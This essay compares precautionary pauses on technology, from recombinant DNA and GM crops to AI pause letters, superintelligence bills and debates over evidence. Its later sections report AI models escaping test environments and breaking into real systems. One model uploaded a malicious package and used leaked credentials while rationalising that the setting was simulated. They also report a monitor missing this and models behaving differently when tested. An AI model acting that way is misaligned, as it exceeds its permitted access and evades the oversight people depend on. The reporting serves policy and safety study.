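Colorado delayed its AI law and then replaced it. In 2024 the state passed an act against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, with duties to start in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about the burden on AI companies and about states regulating one by one. In August 2025 legislators could not agree on how to amend it, so they moved the start date to the end of June 2026. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department later sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency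 Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's criticism that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

The delay gave legislators and businesses time to negotiate, and the new law is easier for companies to follow. But Colorado replaced the original duties before they took effect, so nobody found out what they would have cost or how much discrimination they would have prevented.

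## Holding back a technology until it is shown to be safe

Unlike a learning period, a demand for study before use can prevent people from getting the experience that would justify lifting the restriction. In genetic engineering, biologists demanded such study of one another in 1974 and had rules they could work under within two years. European governments began demanding it of seed companies in 1998, and that argument has lasted for more than 25 years.

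### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result, which they called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he put off the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

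The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The second condition let work resume before anyone had shown it was harmless.

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should still wait. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines, with four grades of laboratory, and applied them to everyone it funded. That year it also certified a weakened strain of *E. coli* that needed special nutrients to grow.

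At a meeting in 1977, specialists in gut infections concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not accidentally become an epidemic germ. In 1979 NIH researchers reported that bacteria carrying the complete DNA of a mouse tumour virus did not infect mice that ate them or were injected with them. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. The historian Susan Wright has argued that politics also contributed to this, because scientists who feared new laws in Congress played down the remaining doubts.

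The feared epidemics never came, so the restrictions were largely unnecessary. They did fairly little harm, but they hindered some useful work. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory, because the guidelines required the highest grade of containment, and the attempt failed. Genentech avoided the problem by building the gene chemically, and its insulin reached patients in the early 1980s.

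The discussion at Asilomar was also narrow. The participants set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering people, and the public had little say. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments for about half a year while a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, studied the question. The panel recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

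### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

From October 1998 until May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops. No law imposed the halt. Companies applied through one member country, other governments could object, and no application won enough votes to pass. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Seven other governments wanted applicants to show that a crop would not harm health or the environment.

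The governments had reasons for caution. Three years earlier, British ministers had admitted that mad cow disease could probably infect people, after years of telling the public that beef was safe. Ecologists did not know how often modified genes would spread to wild plants.

The five governments had asked for legislation, so their demand could be met by passing it. The labelling rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import, after ministers had again failed to agree. The demand to show an absence of harm had no clear point at which it would be met. In 2010 the Commission summarised 25 years of research by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. Many governments kept voting against them. Since 2015 EU law has let each country ban cultivation without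 disputing the safety assessment, and more than half did so within months.

That law was more honest than the halt, because a government may object to GM crops for reasons that no feeding trial can settle, such as a few companies owning the seeds or voters wanting a different kind of farming. A World Trade Organization panel later ruled that the halt was an undue delay. It did most Europeans very little harm, because they had plenty of food and the crops on offer mainly helped farmers to control weeds and insects. American maize growers, who had no vote in Europe, said they were losing about $300 million a year in exports.

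### What the delay to Golden Rice cost

The body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which rice plants produce in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 European scientists developed Golden Rice, which has added genes that let it produce beta-carotene in the grain as well. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that a lack of vitamin A blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Breeders expected the first commercial varieties by 2002, but by 2014 no country had approved the rice for farming.

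They estimated the harm from the delay in India in *disability-adjusted life years*, each a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Under their pessimistic assumptions, rice introduced in 2002 would eventually save 5.57 million of these years, with each future year counted at 3 per cent less than the one before. If the same benefits started ten years later, they would be worth 5.57 million ÷ 1.03¹⁰, or 4.14 million. The difference, 1.4 million life years, is their estimate of the loss. Without discounting, the estimate would be about 2 million.

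They also asked how costly a danger the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. With each life year valued at $500, introducing the rice at once was worth $2.76 billion minus the feared cost. They assumed that the wait would last ten years on average and had a 50 per cent chance of showing that the fear was unfounded. Discounting reduces benefits that arrive after such a wait to 77 per cent of their value, so waiting was worth 0.5 × 0.77 × $2.76 billion, or about $1.07 billion. Waiting was therefore the better choice only if the feared cost exceeded $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over a decade.

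Wesseler and Zilberman call this sum the economic power of the opposition. That name is too strong, because the model estimates how much fear would make the delay rational but can't show that campaigners caused the fear or that ministers reasoned this way. If the government expects an answer in two years instead of ten, a feared cost of $1.46 billion is enough to make waiting rational in the model. Opponents therefore have most to gain from raising a new concern when a decision is near.

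The most serious criticism concerns the starting date. The prototype contained about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice, and a version with about twenty times as much did not arrive until 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Stone argued that breeders were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary rice a decade later. In 2017 Indian scientists reported that plants bred from one version were stunted because the new DNA had landed inside one of the rice's own genes.

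Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002, and that regulation was one cause of the slow breeding. Regulators assess each insertion of DNA separately, so it would have cost too much to develop many insertions in parallel and keep the best. That is a fair point, but it probably does not account for the whole decade. If the rice could have been ready in 2007 under lighter rules, the same method gives a loss of about 660,000 life years.

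Other critics said that vitamin supplements and better diets could also reduce vitamin A deficiency, and the Philippines did reduce it without the rice. The two economists answered that the deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where the alternatives are likely to be expensive. Golden Rice would cost between $3 and $19 per life year saved, according to the earlier study that supplied their Indian data.

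Both sides have overstated their case. A guest article in Scientific American, *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, presented the 1.4 million figure as the harm done by opposition to GM technology, without mentioning the doubts about 2002. Greenpeace called the rice a "failure" because it had done nothing about vitamin A deficiency in almost twenty years, a complaint that Eco-Business' *A Golden Rice Opportunity* describes as self-fulfilling. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021. In April 2024 an appeals court stopped it until the government submitted proof of safety, although the country's regulators had already found the rice as safe as ordinary rice.

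### Why one pause ended and the other lasted

Berg and his colleagues wanted to do the experiments they were deferring, so they had good reason to set conditions that researchers could meet. They feared a specific sequence of events, in which bacteria escape, survive and infect people, and researchers could test each step. The NIH could then settle the question for everyone it funded. European governments, by contrast, lost little by waiting, and some of their objections had nothing to do with safety. The children who might have eaten Golden Rice had the most to lose from delay and hardly any influence over it.

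At Asilomar, scientists judged the safety of work they were keen to resume, and if the hazard had been real, they might well have resumed too soon. Copying the arrangement for AI would carry a similar risk, because the companies best able to design the tests also have the most money at stake.

### The six-month pause and the superintelligence statement

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit the protocols.

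That is the strictest standard of proof in common use, and six months was a short time to meet it. The letter also left unclear whether the pause would end on a fixed date or when the protocols were ready. A fixed date would have ended the pause regardless of what had been learned. If the pause had lasted until the protocols were ready, the laboratories would have had considerable control over when it ended, because they were to help write them. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory stopped work in response. Most of the signatories did not run the laboratories, and nobody had the NIH's power to withhold money from those that continued.

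The Future of Life Institute organised a second appeal on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would be lifted only when there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement had about 71,000 signatures by July 2026.

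The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since evidence could in principle satisfy the first condition. But the statement doesn't specify who decides when a consensus exists, or which scientists count towards it. Just as companies have demanded certainty to block rules, opponents of a technology could keep it banned by pointing to the last few dissenters. The word "broad" gives some protection against this, but not much unless someone is appointed to decide whether the consensus is broad enough.

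Public support is easier to measure, but still open to dispute. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll for the institute in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. From this, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but people can want some regulation without having a view on such a race. Companies seeking to show public support could interpret polls just as loosely.

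### Britain's superintelligence bill

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs Parliament's human rights committee, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with a parliamentary lawyer's help as a first step towards an international agreement, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urging him to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government backing.

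ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ in places from Sobel's version, would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in Britain, with sentences of up to life imprisonment. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a developer who proved that her system would never use those abilities would still be breaking the law, and following a voluntary safety code would not be a defence.

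No finding would automatically lift this ban. Parliament would have to repeal it, so strictly speaking it is not a demand for study before use. A permanent ban can be reasonable if people are confident that the technology is too dangerous to build, but its supporters then have to defend that conclusion and can't describe the law as a pause for research.

Other parts of the draft do respond to evidence. The home secretary would set precautions to keep AI systems from improving at four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. At least every six months, she would have to review her reasons for thinking them adequate and no stricter than necessary. Emergency orders against a particular system would lapse after six months unless she renewed them and explained why to Parliament.

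The draft also shifts part of the burden of proof. If a developer's work materially improves one of the four skills, a court would presume a substantial risk that it could help create superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had disregarded the risk in a way that a reasonable expert would not. If OpenAI had trained GPT-6.2 Astra in Britain, the model's success on the AI Security Institute's simulated network would probably have triggered the presumption. The draft would therefore affect models that companies already sell, as well as future ones.

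Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American counterpart that September. It combines a ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would end once a new federal department was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. Like Europe's labelling rules, this is a condition that a government can meet. But if Congress declined to fund the staff, the pause could last for years without any new evidence of danger.

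### No agreed test of safety

Critics of these proposals can fairly say that nobody knows how to show that a superintelligent system is safe. The AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham in November 2026 that current techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. Supporters reply that a missing test is a reason not to build the system. Both are right, because the lack of a test strengthens the case for holding back but also means that a restriction that waits for one has no foreseeable end.

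Like AI developers today, scientists in 1974 had no test to show that recombinant DNA was safe, and they resumed work by relying on containment. AI developers can't yet rely on containment with much confidence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts that in July OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organisations after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left them connected to the internet. Scientists could use weakened bacteria that die if they escape the lab, but AI so far has no dependable equivalent. Developers have set their own capability thresholds, but these mark where the danger begins and don't show that the safeguards work.

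### Rivals who do not stop

A British ban would not bind laboratories in California or China. If it cost Britain as much as a worldwide ban would but prevented only a twentieth of the loss, the chance of danger needed to justify it under the *C*/*L* threshold would be twenty times as high. According to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, accepts that a national law cannot solve this problem and says that only international agreements can. The draft would therefore oblige the government to seek a treaty.

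Sobel also denies that a country would gain by building superintelligence first. He told the Commons that it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". If he is right, a government should want to stay out of the race whatever its rivals do. The argument is weaker for a government that expects to control the system, or fears that an uncontrolled system built elsewhere would affect it anyway.

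In a House of Lords debate reported by Westminster Brief, a speaker pointed out that more than 98 per cent of the world's nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The same speaker mentioned the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in laboratories, which a British committee proposed in 1984, decades before anyone could keep an embryo alive that long. The limit shows that a country can restrict a technology before it exists and have other countries adopt the same rule. But a 14-day limit is easy to measure, and when the committee proposed it, no company had spent billions trying to exceed it.

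Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 to a "Manchester Compact" on AI that includes human control and checks by independent experts (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). This is much less than a ban, yet President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

### Lost benefits

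Golden Rice is a reminder that people can die while a useful technology is held back. Supporters of the 2025 statement answer that they want to hold back only superintelligence, and that more limited AI tools can still bring better medicine and education. This answer is incomplete if the two are hard to separate, and ControlAI's own draft suggests that they are. It would make developers look for harmless abilities whose improvement also improves a dangerous one. For example, a model that gets better at finding and repairing software faults will usually get better at exploiting them.

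The Golden Rice arithmetic gives a rough idea of when delaying superintelligence would be worthwhile. With future benefits discounted at 3 per cent a year, starting ten years late reduces the value of a permanent stream of benefits by 26 per cent. Suppose a disaster would destroy all the benefits of superintelligence, plus other things worth nine times as much. A ten-year delay that removed the danger would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster was above 2.6 per cent. If the delay only halved the danger, the chance would have to be above 4.1 per cent.

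The value of waiting therefore depends on what researchers learn in the meantime, and a strict ban could limit that. Some safety research may require building more capable models, or using AI to do AI research, which the British draft would prohibit outright. The draft also rules out the defence that an activity was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

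## The dispute over evidence and frontier AI

People who want to delay AI rules and people who want to delay AI itself both complain that the evidence is poor. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government risks entrenching a useless or even harmful rule if it acts early, and leaving people exposed to danger if it waits. Evidence is slow to arrive partly because scientists can't yet reliably predict or explain what a model will do, and partly because developers know a good deal about their models that outsiders don't.

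The choice is less stark than the word "dilemma" suggests, because a government can also adopt an interim measure. The evidence is better for some dangers than for others. By the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues had solid evidence of harm from AI-generated media, but for dangers that depend on future AI abilities they had to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

### Why tests before release can mislead

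Developers test a model before release, partly with *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks that produce a score. Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the difference between how a model performs in these tests and what happens when people use it.

Some benchmarks don't measure the ability they are supposed to measure. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut, without the reasoning the question was meant to test. In experiments, some models have performed worse in tests than elsewhere. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not continue after release.

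Even a sound benchmark can miss problems that appear in use. In one experiment, researchers retrained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Testers also can't anticipate everything users will try. Some safeguards that blocked a harmful request failed when a user rephrased it in the past tense.

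Safety tests can miss a danger or exaggerate it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a system's ability to do harm from its tendency to do it. A test showing that a system can complete a harmful task gives little evidence of when it would attempt the task or whether it would have the access it needs. Both sides of the dispute can therefore have reasonable grounds to dismiss a test they dislike.

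### The case for waiting in 2024

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee those models. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill that month in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling it the "bare minimum" and pointing out that it contained no licensing system.

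Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, asked California's legislature to set the bill aside "for further study". In her letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. She thought the bill neglected harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. She also objected that it relied on standards and tests that nobody had yet written. A week later she and seven other Californian members of the House wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom.

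Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a Californian law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and that this bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. But he wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. One of his main complaints was that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That is an argument for a different rule, and more study of large models would not answer it. In a California State Senate press release, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener also denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

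Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers made a more general argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard", but they defined neither phrase. They also wanted governments to seek more transparency from developers and a system for detecting dangerous abilities "as soon as possible".

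Martin Casado (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understood AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools make possible. He recalled that many people had called GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, too dangerous to release. He saw little effect on security from the much more powerful models that had since been in use for years.

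These authors did not agree on everything, but their case can be put together as follows.

1. A strict rule needs a reasonably clear target, or it will burden useful work without preventing much harm.
2. Nobody has shown that AI adds much to the risk of catastrophe, and the tests that might show it are immature.
3. Existing laws and narrower bills can deal with the harms that AI already causes.
4. Better evidence will arrive in time for governments to act on it.

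It follows that governments should hold off on strict rules against catastrophic risk and support research instead.

Premise 1 is sound, and Lofgren gave a good example. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and few businesses want to build a product on a model that someone else can switch off. Premise 2 was a fair description of 2024, although a lack of good tests is a reason for uncertainty, not confidence. Premise 3 is true but doesn't help much, because a law against deepfakes will not prevent an attack on a power grid.

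The argument depends most on premise 4, which its supporters hardly defended. None of them estimated how long the research would take or how quickly the danger might grow. Bommasani and colleagues came closest by proposing an early-warning system that would let governments know when to stop waiting, but nobody had built one.

### Two meanings of marginal risk

Bommasani and colleagues wanted researchers to compare AI with existing technologies such as internet search engines. This is sensible, because restricting a model achieves little if a terrorist can find the same instructions in a library. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 without AI and 3 in 1,000 with it, so the marginal risk is 2 in 1,000. If the attack would cost $100 billion, AI adds an expected loss of $200 million a year. A rule that removed half of the added risk would be worth up to $100 million a year.

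Casado uses the term more narrowly, for "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental change in policy. The attack in this example might not count under his definition. AI has tripled its likelihood, but the attack is familiar and existing policies already deal with it.

The estimate of a model's risk also depends on the baseline. Ethyl wanted the EPA to judge lead from petrol separately from every other source of lead, and comparing each AI model only with the previous one has a similar effect. If each release makes an attack 20 per cent more likely than the last one did, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after ten releases the attack is about six times as likely. Comparing the latest model with the world before AI would show the whole increase, but would also attribute to the latest model a risk that older models had created. Regulators need the comparison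 with the world before AI to decide whether the danger justifies a rule, and the comparison with the previous model to decide which release to restrict.

### The reply that the evidence is skewed

Casper and colleagues answered in February 2025 that a regulator who relies on existing research will neglect some dangers, because that research isn't a fair sample of what there is to know.

Developers choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an assistant for browsing the web, threatened some users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can easily count a model's openly prejudiced statements, but may overlook the subtler prejudice that remains after a developer has trained the model not to make them.

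A good record can also be a poor guide to rare disasters. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. By the arithmetic used earlier for leaded petrol, nine flights without a loss can't rule out a 28 per cent chance of disaster on each flight.

Finally, Casper and colleagues raise a concern about industry money in AI research. Technology companies do much of the research themselves, and the paper cites a finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some time taken funding from the biggest companies or worked for them.

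A rough calculation shows how much disclosure matters. Suppose one model in ten is seriously dangerous, and outsiders would by now have seen signs of danger in nine out of ten dangerous models. If they have seen no such signs in a particular model, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If they would have seen signs in only three out of ten, the chance falls to about 7 per cent.

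But a skewed sample doesn't show that the hidden evidence is alarming. Some biases may also make the risks look larger, since a researcher who provokes a model into misbehaving has a more striking result to publish than one who tries and fails. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone restrictions on what developers may do, but not to postpone process regulation. On those restrictions, they are closer to Bommasani and colleagues than the tone of their article suggests.

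They also accused Bommasani and colleagues of failing to disclose conflicts of interest. Five of the seventeen authors had commercial ties that the article did not list. Joelle Pineau was vice-president of AI research at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. In October 2024 the group added a notice that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

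The complaint is justified, because a legislator who reads a call for restraint should know who might profit from it. But it doesn't refute the argument, and the same article asked for more transparency from those companies. Casado was more open about his interest, saying at a conference reported by Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist he clearly had "a bias" and should not drive the conversation, although he had been doing so in the debate over SB 1047.

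Casper and colleagues were not entirely fair to their opponents either. In one of their unattributed passages, members of Congress concede that the risks might justify a precaution but add that "current evidence suggests otherwise". With the subject blanked out, the passage reads like a general dismissal of AI risk. In her own letter, Lofgren had used almost the same words about the narrower question of whether the danger from openly released models justified a shutdown requirement. She cited a government review that had just advised monitoring such models instead of restricting them.

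### How the positions moved in 2025

At the time of the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other experts to lead a study of how California should govern AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that evidence includes simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as observed harm. They wrote that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

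One of their historical cases was the energy industry. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide in the air could rise by 25 per cent by 2000, and ExxonMobil's scientists later forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. Another was the early internet. Researchers warned in the 1970s that most operating systems were very hard to secure. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the computers online, but it infected between 5 and 10 per cent of them within a day.

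These examples show that a prediction can be good evidence, but they suggest why predictions of an AI catastrophe deserve less weight. Physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear fission, and climate scientists knew how carbon dioxide traps heat. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a model's abilities would lead to disaster. All three main cases, including tobacco, also turned out to be real dangers, so the comparison can't show how often such warnings are wrong.

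Bommasani and Singer's group also found that the evidence had grown in the months since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had released a Claude model with extra safeguards against weapons development because the company could not rule out the need for them. The group still advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk.

In July 2025, all seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article and three who had worked on the Californian study published a new version of the argument in *Science*. The new version now acknowledged that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, citing tobacco and fossil fuels. It dropped the sentence about a high evidentiary standard and said that policymakers should not remain idle while evidence was limited. It also disclosed its authors' commercial ties.

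The seventeen now treated missing evidence as a reason to require companies to disclose more, as Casper and colleagues had urged five months earlier. The seventeen still did not support strict limits on AI, and the two groups could still disagree about when the evidence would justify stricter rules. In 2026, some of the evidence that Lofgren had found missing began to appear.

### Claude's break-ins during tests

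On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into systems at three organisations during hacking exercises. It had found the break-ins by searching 141,006 runs of the exercises. The company at first described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation.

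In the most serious case, the company had asked Claude Mythos 5 to find hidden information on a fictional network. The model reached the real internet through a configuration error. It then registered an account on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a real security company's database.

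Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its working notes that this was a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later reran the episode from various points, adding clues that the internet was real. With these clues, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue the task. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

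This is strong evidence of the evaluation gap. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown that any model would behave so badly, because none of them combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The configuration error was only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

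But these incidents are much weaker evidence of catastrophic danger. The company had told the models to hack something and had switched off their usual safeguards. The models never worked together, hid what they had done or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. One internal model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, although reruns suggest this was partly luck. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

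The company also searched 481 million other transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the search had flagged. In a separate experiment, one of Anthropic's new monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

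### The test that was meant to last

The UK AI Security Institute's result in December came from a better-controlled test. According to Help Net Security, the institute gave GPT-6.2 Astra only an objective, and the model formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built its own tools until it controlled the research part of a simulated company network. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is strong evidence that it can do this reliably. At 95 per cent confidence, its true success rate under those conditions is at least 78 per cent.

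The conditions made the task easier than the institute (AISI) had intended. A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Mathur, quotes the institute as saying that the models had begun "from a position of assumed compromise". The institute had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The new test also lacked active defenders, which AISI had already listed as a limitation of its earlier tests.

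However, the institute stressed that the result shows only the minimum these models can do, Engadget reports. More money, better supporting software or a skilled human partner could improve it. The researchers did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which an estimate of marginal risk would require. The test does show a large increase over earlier AI, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It remains uncertain how much the models add to what a criminal group can already do, and whether defenders will gain as much from them.

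By December 2026 it was no longer reasonable to call the danger of AI hacking hypothetical. But neither the tests nor the real break-ins had killed anyone, so Lofgren's statement about mass casualties had still not been refuted.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI is speeding up its own development, governments may have less time to study it than the supporters of waiting assumed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November it estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers were still in control.

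If the rate is right, a one-year-old model is now about as far behind the newest one as a two-year-old model used to be. A study that takes as long as before will therefore be more out of date when it appears. This weakens premise 4 of the case for waiting.

The estimate falls far short of showing that a catastrophe is approaching. It is based on benchmark scores, which have the weaknesses already described, and it covers only one company. Staff who used the best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's progress had only doubled. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D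 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that AI might be less than a year from improving itself without human help. He calls this a naive extrapolation, and one year of faster progress is a weak basis for it.

Outsiders also can't check some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk, because Anthropic redacted them. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. The second reason is a good one, but the public still faces the problem of selective disclosure that Casper and colleagues had described. METR's independence only partly makes up for this. It takes no payment from AI companies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it does accept free use of their models.

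Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold that its own safety policy set for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on a forecast about future models rather than on observations of current ones. Casado had not thought that kind of evidence sufficient for a law.

### Rapid progress without a catastrophe

A person can accept all these findings and still doubt that catastrophe is close. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued for a position between preparing for superintelligence to transform society and leaving things as they are. Bommasani and Narayanan had signed the 2024 article. The three now expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.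 They also think AI does very well on tasks whose results are easy to check and much less well on open-ended ones, and that this gap is widening. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

The year's evidence is consistent with much of this. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the AI Security Institute's test was pass-or-fail, based on whether the model obtained the administrator's password data. Neither shows that AI can run a company or plan a long campaign against people trying to stop it.

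Their argument is less reassuring about hacking, because it is easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has succeeded. Slow adoption doesn't help either, since a hospital that takes years to adopt AI may also take years to replace its old software, while an attacker can use a new model without waiting for the hospital. Building resilience is a good answer if it's done in time, and it doesn't require agreement on how likely a catastrophe is.

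### How far the tobacco comparison holds

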